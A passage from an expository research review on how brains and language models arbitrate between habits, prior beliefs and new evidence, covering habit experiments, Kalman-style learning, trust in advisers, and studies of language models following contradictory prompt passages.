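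If we take the weighted average literally, it is hard to see why habitual actions should be faster. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) points out that if both systems compute their outputs in parallel and the brain then mixes them, planning is always involved. An alternative is that the brain recognises a familiar context and retrieves a balance between habit and planning that it learned there earlier.

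### Habits that count repetitions

So far, this report has treated a habit as a stored value that rises and falls with reward. In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed instead that a habit grows stronger each time someone performs the action, whatever reward follows. In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call key parts of the usual match between habits and model-free learning "tenuous".

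Wagner and colleagues used a version of this idea that counts sequences of three actions. The strength of a habit is the proportion of times that a person's last two actions led to a particular third one:

$$R(a) = \frac{\text{times } a \text{ followed these two actions}}{\text{times any action followed them}}.$$

If someone has pressed the same two-key sequence 100 times and pressed K next on 90 of those occasions, $R(\text{K})$ is 0.9, even if K has never earned anything.

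When a rat starts receiving spoiled pellets, each pellet lowers the cached value of pressing, so a habit based on that value weakens without outside help. But a habit based on repetition keeps getting stronger, because every press adds to the count, and something else has to stop the rat from pressing before the count can start to fall.

Wagner and colleagues had 60 people press one of four keys to match a target's position, with 600 milliseconds to respond. Over two days they completed 14 blocks of 480 trials. In some blocks the targets secretly followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, and in others their order was random. On 15 per cent of trials two targets appeared and people could choose either one. One had an 80 per cent chance of a reward and the other 20 per cent, and people knew which positions were better. In the sequence blocks, one of the two targets was always the next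 step, so the habit could lead to either the better or the worse choice.

People made the better choice about 85 per cent of the time overall. Compared with the random blocks, they did so more often when the sequence led to the better target and less often when it led to the worse one. The basic model of these choices adds up a goal and a habit:

$$p(\text{better choice}) = \sigma(\theta_Q\,\Delta Q + \theta_R\,\Delta R),$$

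where $\Delta Q$ is the difference in learned value between the two options, $\Delta R$ is the difference in repetition strength, the $\theta$s are weights, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Models with the repetition term fitted clearly better than models without it.

Wagner and colleagues' comparison does not establish their conclusion that repetition alone builds the habit. The rival models learned one value for each of the four positions. None learned a value for pressing a key at a particular point in the sequence, so the comparison did not test a reward-based habit for the sequence.

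They also tested whether people hold the habit back when it conflicts with the goal. Across the whole group, models that allowed this did slightly better, but by less than two standard errors. When participants were analyzed individually, the best of these models had substantial support over the basic model in 30 people, the basic model had substantial support over it in 7, and the other 23 were unclear. On the second day, the 30 people's choices depended less on learned value than other participants' did, so they weren't simply the most goal-driven.

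Reaction times suggest that when habit and goal agreed, people leaned towards the better key before they began to weigh the two targets, and that when habit and goal conflicted, evidence for the better choice built up more slowly. Wagner and colleagues interpret the slowing as a sign that people were inhibiting the habit, but interference from the habit could also cause it without any inhibition.

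Counting repetitions could also produce behavior that looks like cost-benefit arbitration. As people repeat an action, they rely less on planning, as they would if they had judged further planning not worth the effort. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* raises both possibilities and notes that adding 1 to a counter is much simpler than working out costs and benefits. But a counter alone can't explain Kool and colleagues' result, because the stakes changed at random from trial to trial.

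Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024), in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, found that people's previous button presses influenced their later ones regardless of reward, but more people tended to alternate than to repeat. In their task the correct answer alternated more often than it repeated, so people may have learned to alternate.

### Switching costs and the posterior putamen

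How much people slow down when they override a habit may be a more sensitive measure than how many mistakes they make. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) trained people for three days to feed cookies to aliens, showing them some cookies 3.5 times as often as others. They then made one reward worthless, so people had to switch to the other response. Switching slowed people down more for the heavily trained cookies.

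This could happen without a habit interfering. The switching cost is the response time after the change minus the response time during training, and people had become faster at the heavily trained cookies during training. Even if they responded equally fast to both kinds after the change, the heavily trained cookies would show the larger switching cost. Michiels and colleagues argue that losing the benefit of training is enough to show a habit, but acknowledge that animal researchers require heavily trained performance to become worse than lightly trained performance.

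Their brain data suggest a role for the posterior putamen, which earlier work had linked to habit. The posterior putamen was more active for the heavily trained cookies during training, and people with more activity in its left side later had larger switching costs ($r = 0.48$). That correlation did not survive correction for the more than 25 regions tested. Magnetic stimulation of the left premotor cortex, which is connected to the putamen, improved accuracy both in training and after the change, so it may have improved performance in general.

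*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about the same region. The 199 participants swiped left or right to collect gold and silver coins, and then learned that one kind of coin had become worthless. Some people then swiped almost entirely for the other coin, while others kept swiping about equally for both. The researchers trained a classifier on brain activity recorded from 108 healthy people before the coin lost its value. The classifier used activity in the left posterior putamen to distinguish the two groups, scoring 0.67 in 36 new people and 0.74 in 55 psychiatric patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

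People who later remembered which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be in the goal-directed group. Some of the "habitual" people may therefore have wanted the right coin but forgotten how to get it. The classifier still performed above chance after the researchers adjusted for task-related, psychological and demographic differences. This shows that the region carries information about how people will behave, but doesn't establish that it causes the behavior.

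### The case against two systems

If habits gradually take over with practice, overtraining should produce them in people as it does in rats. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to show this had failed. Hardwick's experiment suggests that the habits were there but people had time to override them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a failure to find a habit can always be explained by a test that gave people too much time.

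A poor score on a habit test may reflect weak planning rather than a strong habit. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* cites a brain-imaging study of a common test in which people must withhold responses that are no longer rewarded. The condition of the brain network linked to goal-directed action explained about 50 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 23 to 34 per cent for the habit network.

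The two-step game has a similar weakness. Feher da Silva and Hare argued in 2020 that people who only plan, but misunderstand how the game works, can look as if they are mixing planning with model-free learning. With fuller instructions, people's choices became mostly model-based. One reply is that people planned more when the stakes were higher in Kool and colleagues' newer game, which a fixed misunderstanding wouldn't explain. But someone with a single system might also think harder when more money is at stake.

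Stress once looked like a good way to separate the systems, because early studies found that stressed people kept performing actions whose outcomes they no longer wanted. Later results were mixed, and one recent attempt to repeat the original finding failed. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, put about half of 129 people through a mock job interview or an ice-cold foot bath with difficult arithmetic. Everyone then practised responses that earned money or avoided losing it. In the final test, people were slower and made more mistakes when the practised response was the wrong one, so they had formed a habit that stress could have strengthened. But stress made no detectable difference, and the data were about five times more likely if stress had no effect than if it had one. This weakens one of the arguments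 for the two-system view, though it doesn't refute the view itself.

Some habits may also be more sensitive to outcomes than the definition implies. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, taught 41 people that certain symbols and buttons went with particular currencies. Seeing a symbol then made people favour the button for the same currency, even though they had never practised the two together. When the researchers announced that one currency had become worthless, its symbol stopped having this effect. They had expected activity to rise in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which controls when to exert control according to one cost-benefit theory, but it fell. They think the current value of the reward was available all along. The result may not apply to overtrained actions, because a response to a symbol differs from a habit built by thousands of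 repetitions.

Two distinct systems could also cooperate. *Hierarchical Action Control* contrasts the usual view, in which habits and goal-directed actions compete, with one in which they collaborate. For example, a planner might choose a whole practised sequence, which then runs automatically. Kool and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the planner simulates experiences during rest and the cache learns from them. If the cache then agreed with the plan, that would add little support for the plan, because both came from the same internal model.

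### Arbitration without separate systems

Habits and goal-directed behaviour are partly separate, at least in rats, since damage to the dorsolateral striatum prevents habits from forming but leaves goal-directed behaviour intact. The human evidence is less clear, and it gives little support to the idea that a score on a habit test measures the balance between two self-contained systems, or that a dedicated arbitrator sets that balance.

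We can ask how much past practice should count against the present value of an outcome without accepting either idea. In Wagner and colleagues' equation, habit and goal are two terms in a sum, and a single system could compute both. Something still has to set their weights, and the experiments on deadlines and stakes suggest that these weights can change from one trial to the next.

Reliability still matters in a cost-benefit account, because planning helps more when the cached values are uncertain. But if habits come from repetition alone, their reliability is harder to measure. A repetition count doesn't predict reward, so it produces none of the reward prediction errors from which Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty's model calculates reliability. The count could instead be scored on how well it predicts the person's next action, but it would score perfectly for someone who makes the same mistake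 every time. To find out whether such a habit is any good, the brain has to check it against something other than the record of past repetitions.

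## How does the brain tell real change from noise and good advice from bad?

New evidence can show that an old habit or belief is wrong, but a single piece of it can mislead. If a bus ride takes much longer than usual, the route may have changed, or traffic may just have been bad that day. Commuters who react to every delay will keep changing their plans for nothing, but if they ignore every delay, they will be late for weeks after a real change.

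### One long bus ride

Suppose the commuter believes that the ride usually takes 10 minutes, and today it takes 18. How far the belief should move depends on two variances. The prior variance measures how unsure the commuter was beforehand about the usual time, and the noise variance measures how much single rides scatter around it. Together they give the Kalman gain:

$$K = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \text{new belief} = \text{old belief} + K\,(\text{observation} - \text{old belief}).$$

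With a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 12, the gain is 4/16, or 0.25, so the belief moves a quarter of the way to the observation, from 10 to 12. This is Bayes' rule applied to bell-shaped distributions. The new belief is an average of the old belief and the observation, each weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Here the old belief is three times as precise as the observation, so the new belief is three times as close to the old belief as to the observation.

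The gain plays the same role as the learning rate $\alpha$ in model-free learning, except that it changes with experience. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* gives the rule that each observation shrinks the variance by the fraction $K$. After the long ride, the commuter's variance is therefore 3. If the usual time never changes, the gain will be 1/5 for the next ride and 1/6 for the one after, so each new ride will get less weight than the one before.

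Volatility stops this decline. If the usual time itself drifts, an old belief slowly goes out of date, so the commuter has to add the drift's variance to the belief's variance before each new ride. A drift variance of 1 raises the belief's variance from 3 back to 4 and keeps the gain at 0.25. With a drift variance of 6, the prior variance settles at 12 and the gain at 0.5, so the same 18-minute ride moves the belief from 10 to 14 minutes.

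Noise instead lowers the gain. If single rides scattered three times as much, with a variance of 36, a prior variance of 4 would give a gain of 0.1, and the belief would move only to 10.8 minutes. Learning is hard because, as *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* points out, volatility and noise both produce surprising outcomes but require opposite changes in the learning rate. Either could explain the 18-minute ride, but later rides can help tell them apart. Rides of 18, 9 and 11 minutes suggest bad traffic on one day, while 18, 17 and 19 suggest a new route.

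### Learning faster in a changing world

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust their learning rate in this way. Eighteen volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct on each trial. In the 120-trial stable phase, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time. In the 170-trial volatile phase, one colour was correct 80 per cent of the time, but the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the volunteers had the volatile phase first. Each colour also carried a random number of points, so it sometimes made sense to choose the less likely one.

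People learned faster in the volatile phase. Behrens and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner, which estimates the chance of blue, how fast that chance is changing, and how steady the rate of change is. Fifteen trials after the chance of blue fell from 75 to 20 per cent, the ideal learner still assigned substantial probability to both a run of bad luck and a real change. After about 25 more trials, its uncertainty was low again.

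The ideal learner's learning rates were within one standard error of the human average in both phases. According to the supplement by Behrens and colleagues, the ideal learner also predicted 87 per cent of people's choices, compared with 85 per cent for a model with one learning rate per person and 86 per cent for a model with a separate rate for each phase. These margins are small, but the ideal learner had no fitted learning rates, while the other two models had 18 and 36.

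The experiment had no phase that was stable but much noisier. A learner that sped up after any run of large errors, as one using Pearce and Hall's running average would, would also have learned faster in the volatile phase. So the result shows that people learn faster when the world changes, but not that they can tell change from noise.

Behrens and colleagues also scanned 18 people doing a shorter version of the task. When people saw the outcome of a trial, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the ideal learner's estimate of volatility. People with a stronger effect had higher learning rates overall. In earlier work they cite, monkeys with damage to this region based each choice only on the latest outcome, so the region may be needed for using a longer history. The scans are weaker evidence, partly because the difference in learning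 rate between the phases fell short of statistical significance in the scanner.

### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Someone who checks the weather forecast every morning knows it is sometimes wrong, so one wet day after a dry forecast is no reason to stop trusting it. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, call this known unreliability expected uncertainty. If the forecasts suddenly become much worse, perhaps because of El Niño, the person faces unexpected uncertainty and may predict the weather better by looking at the clouds.

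Yu and Dayan propose that two brain chemicals signal uncertainty, with acetylcholine signalling expected uncertainty and norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline) signalling unexpected uncertainty. They illustrate the idea with a task in which several coloured arrows appear before a target. The arrow of one colour usually points to the side where the target will appear, and the others point left or right at random. The experimenter occasionally changes which colour is informative, without warning.

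When the trusted arrow points the wrong way, the learner has to decide whether this was one of its ordinary failures or whether another colour has taken over. In Yu and Dayan's model, the learner should assume a change if

$$\text{NE} > \frac{\text{ACh}}{0.5 + \text{ACh}}.$$

ACh is the estimated chance that the trusted arrow is wrong on any one trial, and NE is the learner's doubt about whether it is still the right arrow to trust. The rule is easier to understand when rearranged:

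$$0.5 \times \text{NE} > \text{ACh} \times (1 - \text{NE}).$$

An arrow that no longer means anything misses half the time, so the left side is the probability that the colour has changed and the old arrow misses. The right side is the probability that nothing has changed and the arrow misses anyway. If the arrow normally misses 1 per cent of the time, a single miss justifies a switch when the probability of a change was already 2 per cent. If it normally misses 30 per cent of the time, that probability has to exceed 37.5 per cent.

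Yu and Dayan then simulated what happens when either signal is too weak. With norepinephrine halved, the model kept relying on the old arrow after the colour had changed. With acetylcholine halved, it repeatedly mistook ordinary misses for changes. Halving both did less harm than halving either one, because the model's lower sensitivity to change partly offset its underestimate of how often ordinary misses occur.

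These are simulations, but some animal experiments fit them. In one that Yu and Dayan cite, rats that had to switch from spatial to visual cues in a maze learned the new cues faster on a drug that raises norepinephrine. The drug does not make rats better learners in general. In the model, being quicker to suspect a change would hurt performance where changes are rare. Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty* describes a 2016 study by Marshall, Mathys and colleagues that assigned the two chemicals similar roles in people.

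The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the learner already knows. Yu and Dayan acknowledge that a learner with a richer model can come to expect changes that once surprised it. For example, a forecast viewer who has lived through several El Niño years may know roughly how often forecasts become unreliable, and for how long.

### One event or two

The Kalman gain does not depend on the size of the surprise. With a gain of 0.25, a bus ride of 80 minutes would move the commuter's belief from 10 minutes to 27.5. But if the bus broke down, the ride gives almost no information about how long the journey usually takes. An ideal learner therefore also has to judge whether the observation and the belief are about the same thing.

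The brain faces the same problem whenever a sight and a sound arrive together. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the brain treats the puppet's moving mouth and the voice as one event. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) studied a simpler version in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*. A brief flash and a burst of noise each came from one of five positions, from 10 degrees left of centre to 10 degrees right, and people reported where they saw the flash and where they heard the sound. The analysis covered 19 people.

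*Modeling the Perception of Audiovisual Distance* divides the ideal calculation into four steps. The observer estimates where the sound came from if it shared a cause with the flash, then where it came from if it did not, then the probability of a shared cause, and finally combines the results:

$$\hat{s} = p_{\text{shared}}\,\hat{s}_{\text{fused}} + (1 - p_{\text{shared}})\,\hat{s}_{\text{separate}}.$$

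The fused estimate weights the flash and the sound by their precision. People locate sights much more precisely than sounds, so this estimate lies close to the flash. The separate estimate ignores the flash. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the flash and the sound share a cause. The calculation starts from a prior, which Körding and colleagues estimated at 0.28, and the resulting probability falls as the gap between the flash and the sound becomes harder to explain by imprecise hearing.

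With their fitted values, the formula gives the following results for a sound that the listener senses straight ahead, at 0 degrees:

| Flash sensed at | Probability of a shared cause | Fused estimate | Final estimate of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.36 | 4.6° | 1.6° |
| 10° | 0.27 | 9.2° | 2.5° |
| 20° | 0.07 | 18.4° | 1.3° |
| 30° | 0.005 | 27.7° | 0.1° |

The flash at 20 degrees moves the estimate about half as far as the flash at 10, and the flash at 30 hardly moves it. The bottom of the table is more prediction than finding, because only 2 of the 25 pairs of positions in the experiment were as much as 20 degrees apart. But the flash influenced the perceived position of the sound less as the gap grew, and the model explained 97 per cent of the variance in people's responses with four fitted parameters. A model that always fuses the two signals explained much less of the variation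 in how far the flash shifted the sound's perceived position. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* reviews later work and describes the same gradual shift from combining signals to keeping them apart.

In another experiment that Körding and colleagues analysed, people also reported whether the flash and the sound had one source or two. When they reported two, they placed the sound further from the flash than it was. In the model, this happens because hearing is imprecise, and people are most likely to report two sources on trials when random error has made the sound seem far from the flash.

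After a very large surprise, a learner should largely abandon the old belief if the world has changed, but keep it unchanged if the surprise had an unrelated cause. Often the learner can tell which happened only by observing more. An 80-minute ride on Monday looks like a breakdown, but if the rides on Tuesday and Wednesday are just as long, the commuter should find another way to work.

### An adviser against one's own experience

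Advice poses a further problem because it may reflect the speaker's interests more than the facts. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues, 2020), players predicted whether a blue or a green card would come up. Before each of the 160 draws, they watched a two-second video of an adviser holding up one of the colours. The advisers had better information than the players, but were paid to help at some times and mislead at others. Their advice was right on only 56 per cent of trials. Players could also learn from past draws which colour was currently more common. The reliability of the advice and the odds of the colours changed independently, and each had stable and volatile periods.

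The analysis covered 38 people. In volatile periods, they predicted less accurately, followed the advice less often and bet fewer points. These effects were larger when the advice was volatile than when the cards were. A simulated player who ignored volatility earned about 22 fewer points than one who tracked it.

The model that best described people's choices weights each source by its precision:

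$$w_{\text{advice}} = \frac{\zeta\,\pi_{\text{advice}}}{\zeta\,\pi_{\text{advice}} + \pi_{\text{cards}}}, \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the player's estimate of how often the adviser is right, or of how often a colour comes up, and $\zeta$ is a bias towards the adviser, where 1 means no bias. Suppose the adviser shows blue, and the player thinks the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and that blue comes up 40 per cent of the time. The precisions are 6.25 and 4.17, so without bias the advice gets a weight of 0.6, and the estimated chance of blue is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.64$.

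An adviser who is right only 20 per cent of the time gets the same weight, because someone who reliably misleads is informative too. The estimated chance of blue is then 0.28, so the player should choose green.

Diaconescu and colleagues found that activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex varied with the balance between the two sources, the cards and the adviser. This region overlapped with the one where Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty had found signals of how reliable planning and habit were, so the same area may help to weigh different kinds of source. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and part of the midbrain became more active as people relied more on the cards, while the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex became more active as they relied more on the adviser.

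### Different people, different strategies

A model that fits a whole group best may fit many of its members badly. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, looked for such differences in two online studies, with 126 and 493 people. On each trial, people watched another player open one of two boxes to get an orange or a blue token. They then chose a token themselves and saw whether it paid. The other player supposedly knew which colour was currently more valuable, so people could work out the better token from that player's choices as well as from their own winnings. (The "player" was in fact a simple learning algorithm.)

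Charpentier and colleagues made each source more or less reliable. In some blocks a box gave its usual colour 80 per cent of the time, and in others only 60 per cent, which made it harder to tell what the other player was after. The odds that the better token would pay varied in the same way. In their arbitration model, the weight on observation is

$$\omega = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_{\text{obs}} - R_{\text{exp}} + \delta)}},$$

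where the two $R$s are reliabilities between −1 and 1, calculated mainly from the size of the latest prediction errors, and $\delta$ is a personal preference for one source. With reliabilities of 0.5 for observation and −0.5 for experience, and no preference, observation gets a weight of 0.73.

On average, people behaved roughly as this model predicts. They followed the other player more when their own results had been inconsistent, and less when the boxes had been inconsistent. But when Charpentier and colleagues assigned each person to the model that fitted them best, only about a quarter or fewer adjusted the weight from trial to trial:

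| Best-fitting strategy | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Weight changes with reliability | 21% | 27% |
| Fixed mixture of both sources | 11% | 32% |
| Observation only | 32% | 19% |
| Own experience only | 17% | 5% |
| Neither, such as preferring one colour | 20% | 17% |

The people who adjusted the weight learned fastest after the better token changed. The share of people in each group is less certain. The share using a fixed mixture went from 11 per cent in one study to 32 per cent in the other, and across each whole sample the fixed mixture fitted about as well as the adjustable weight, so those two groups are hard to tell apart. Even so, many people in both studies used only one source when a second was available.

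Charpentier and colleagues also compared the groups' questionnaire answers. People who adjusted the weight scored higher on trait anxiety than those who used neither source. Earlier research would predict the opposite, because it linked anxiety to trouble adapting to changes in uncertainty. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had to pool both samples to do it.

### Where people depart from the ideal

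Players in Diaconescu and colleagues' study gave the adviser more weight than the precisions justified. The average bias was a factor of about 2.8, after conversion from the model's logarithmic scale. In the blue card example, that raises the weight on the advice from 0.6 to 0.81 and the estimated chance of blue from 0.64 to 0.72. A version of the model that assumed ideal learning described the players' choices much less well.

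But this bias isn't clearly a mistake. Players knew from the instructions that the adviser would on average have better information than they did, which is a reason to lean towards the advice before seeing how it turns out. The precision-weighted average is also not the ideal way to combine two independent clues about a card. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time multiplies the odds on blue by 4. Odds of 4 to 6 become 16 to 6, a probability of 0.73, which is almost exactly the biased player's estimate. In other cases the bias makes the estimate worse. If the adviser is right 60 per cent of the time and blue comes up 20 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives blue a chance of 0.27, the unbiased average gives 0.36 and the biased one 0.46.

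The study also lacked a comparison with an indirect clue from a source other than a person, so the extra weight might reflect trust in people or might apply to any source that the instructions recommend.

In other experiments, people favoured their own experience. In *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning* (Pärnamets and Olsson, 2020), 81 people chose between two options that could each give an electric shock. Before each choice, a face on the screen looked towards one of the options. Two of the four faces tended to look at the more dangerous option, and the other two looked at random. According to the best-fitting model, 72 of the 81 people gave more weight to what they had learned about the options than to the faces. That may have been reasonable, since half of the faces were uninformative.

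People learned which faces to trust and applied that knowledge to new options. On the first choice in later rounds, when they knew nothing about the options, they picked the safer one between 68 and 84 per cent of the time with an informative face, and about half the time with an uninformative face.

People had more trouble weighing fear correctly. One informative face and one uninformative face looked frightened, and people gave both extra influence. This helped when the face was informative, but people made fewer safe choices with the frightened uninformative face than with the neutral uninformative one. A frightened look may be a good sign of danger in ordinary life, but here it was unrelated to whether the face was worth following, and people didn't learn to discount it.

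In Charpentier and colleagues' task, the size of a reward had a similar effect. People relied more on their own experience after winning more than 25 points, although the number of points was unrelated to which token was more likely to pay. Part of this effect may come from winning at all, because the comparison trials included some that paid nothing.

People's learning is also inexact, and they don't seem to allow for this. Someone who knows that their stored estimate contains such errors should be less certain of it, which raises the prior variance and gives new evidence more weight. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* found that models with this correction described people's decisions less well than a model without it. If people ignore these errors, they are too sure of their old beliefs, and new evidence moves them too little.

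## When a prompt contradicts a language model's knowledge, which one wins?

Early tests suggested that language models also give new evidence too little weight, because they often repeated what they had learned in training even when a passage in the prompt contradicted it. Two years later, other researchers found that models would abandon nearly any stored answer when the prompt included a fluent passage contradicting it. Both findings were sound, and much of the later work tries to explain why they differ.

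### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names. For example, they took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. Their main model, T5, had learned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. A version trained on general questions rarely gave the new name more than half the time, and gave the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time. A version trained on questions about news gave the original answer up to 75 per cent of the time. The remaining answers matched neither name.

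Their measure of stubbornness leaves those other answers out:

$$M_R = \frac{\text{stored answers}}{\text{stored answers} + \text{answers from the passage}}.$$

A model that gives the stored answer 20 times in 100, the passage's answer 50 times and something else 30 times has a ratio of 20/70, or 29 per cent. On familiar material, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent as T5 grew from 60 million parameters (adjustable weights) to 11 billion.

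The ratio was much higher for familiar questions. In one comparison, it was 29.5 per cent on questions from the training set and 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers had never come up in training. The second figure is hard to interpret because Longpre and colleagues selected questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage in the prompt. Those answers may have come from the passage rather than from training, in which case the swapped name didn't contradict anything the model had stored.

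In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first asked eight models each question without a passage to find their stored answers. They then gave the models passages that contradicted those answers. When the researchers only swapped names in existing passages, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly kept their stored answers. This is understandable, since one such passage made London the capital of the USA but left the Washington Monument in the city. When the models instead saw fluent passages written by ChatGPT, with no passage supporting the stored answer, ChatGPT kept its stored answer only 3.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4 8.9 per cent. Both tests used the same models, so the difference in results came from the passages.

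These low percentages count a model as following the passage whether the passage was right or wrong, so they don't measure how gullible the models were. ChatGPT had answered about as many of the questions wrongly as rightly, and where a stored answer was wrong, the passage argued for the true one. A model that had the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal* was right to switch when a passage named Otto Preminger, but a model was wrong to accept Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France. The models also had instructions to answer from the evidence they were given.

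When shown one passage supporting their stored answer and one opposing it, ChatGPT kept its answer 43 per cent of the time and GPT-4 65 per cent. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but that seems wrong, because two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out under Bayes' rule. A model with a confident stored answer should therefore nearly always keep it, and by that standard ChatGPT gave up its answer too often. The effect of passage order is a clearer problem, because order is not evidence for either answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, kept its stored answer 33 per cent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 per cent when the opposing one did.

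### Thirty-one models and the capital of Poland

To test how much such results depend on the model, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city test that Yu and colleagues had run on the older Pythia and GPT-2 models, and added two newer families, Qwen3 from Alibaba and Ministral-3 from Mistral. The 31 models had between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. The 47,299 prompts followed the form of the Poland prompt and paired 218 countries with the capitals of other countries. Smaller sets covered athletes' sports, authors of books, company headquarters, company founders and official languages.

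On average, the models kept the stored answer for 30 per cent of the capitals, 58 per cent of the official languages and 7 per cent of the company headquarters. Larger models tended to keep it more often. The rank correlation between model size and how often the stored answer was kept was 0.48 for capitals and 0.53 over all six kinds of fact, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a larger model always keeps more.

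The correlation was about 0.8 for athletes, authors and companies, partly because small models had never stored the facts. Capitals and official languages gave the lowest correlations, and they are a fairer test because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85 per cent of them unprompted. The trend also varies between families. The correlation for capitals was 0.82 among the Pythia models and only 0.14 among the post-trained Qwen3 models. Even within Pythia, the trend wasn't smooth. When the choice was only between the two cities, the 2.8-billion-parameter model favoured the real capital 71 per cent of the time and the 12-billion-parameter model did so 49 per cent of the time.

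Yu and colleagues had also found that models give the real capital despite a contradictory prompt more often for countries that are common in the training text. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't have the training data for every model, so they used the frequency of each country's name in general English text instead. By their criteria, 17 of the 31 models clearly showed the effect. Pythia-12B gave the stored capital for 11 per cent of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 75 per cent of prompts about the most common tenth.

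The effect vanished in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the two largest Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the stored capital in this format, for rare or common countries, so there was little room for a trend to appear. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 14B model without post-training gave the stored capital for 21 to 32 per cent of prompts in every frequency group and showed no trend either. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may firmly store facts about even rare countries. They also acknowledge that general word frequency may be a poor guide to what was in the training data.

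Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. On questions about capitals, it lowered the share of stored answers by an average of 10 points in Qwen3 and 14 in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 41 in the ordinary assistant version. On questions about who wrote a book, the share fell by 60 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rose by 62 in the Ministral-3 assistant of the same size. The researchers gave every model raw text to continue, without the chat format assistants normally get, and allowed only ten tokens for the answer. The reasoning models had no chance to reason, so their results may not carry over to ordinary use.

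### How the question and the claim are worded

Rewording the question had the largest effects in this experiment. After the sentence that makes London the capital of Poland, the prompt can continue with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" or with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B gave the stored capital 0 per cent of the time with the question and 95 per cent of the time with "Of course". The body of the paper reports this 95-point swing, but the abstract gives a figure of 80 points, which matches the swings among Pythia models when the researchers varied the phrasing and kept the false statement and any text after it the same.

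Neither phrasing contains evidence about Poland. "Of course" tends to come before common knowledge, so "Warsaw" is a likely continuation, and a question after a statement looks like a reading exercise. The model may be predicting a different kind of text in each case without any change in what it has stored about Poland.

Other changes had effects that are hard to defend as a response to evidence:

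| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| The false statement appears twice | Every Pythia model favours the false capital in 85 to 97 per cent of prompts |
| "is London" becomes "is not London" | Pythia-12B's preference for the false capital falls from 51 to 9 per cent, but Pythia-160M's stays at about 96 |
| About 128 tokens on plant cells come before the question | False answers rise from 29 to 93 per cent in Pythia-2.8B, but fall by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model |
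| A fluent passage elaborates the false claim | False answers rise in all 31 models, by between 1 and 57 points |

Repeating the unsupported sentence overturned the stored answer in most cases. The negation result suggests that the smallest Pythia model was mostly copying a city from the prompt, regardless of what the sentence claimed about it. Only the fluent passage had an effect in the same direction in every case, as Xie and colleagues' results would predict.

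The false claim can also take many forms. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. To count as following the claim that London is the capital of France, a model had to say yes when asked about London and no when asked about Paris. This guards against models that tend to give the same answer to every yes-or-no question. For each model, they kept only the facts it answered correctly without the claim, and they dropped two models that knew too few facts.

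Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and talking to the model as if to a small child were all more persuasive than average. The phrase "might be", questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?" and reports of what someone's brother believes were less persuasive.

Some of the ranking is reasonable, since a speaker who says "might be" offers weaker support and a brother's opinion about France is weak evidence. But a command or a childish tone provides no support. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also persuasive, though a model that then answers "London" may be going along with the supposition. The ranking averages over 16 models, so it doesn't show how large each effect is in any one of them.

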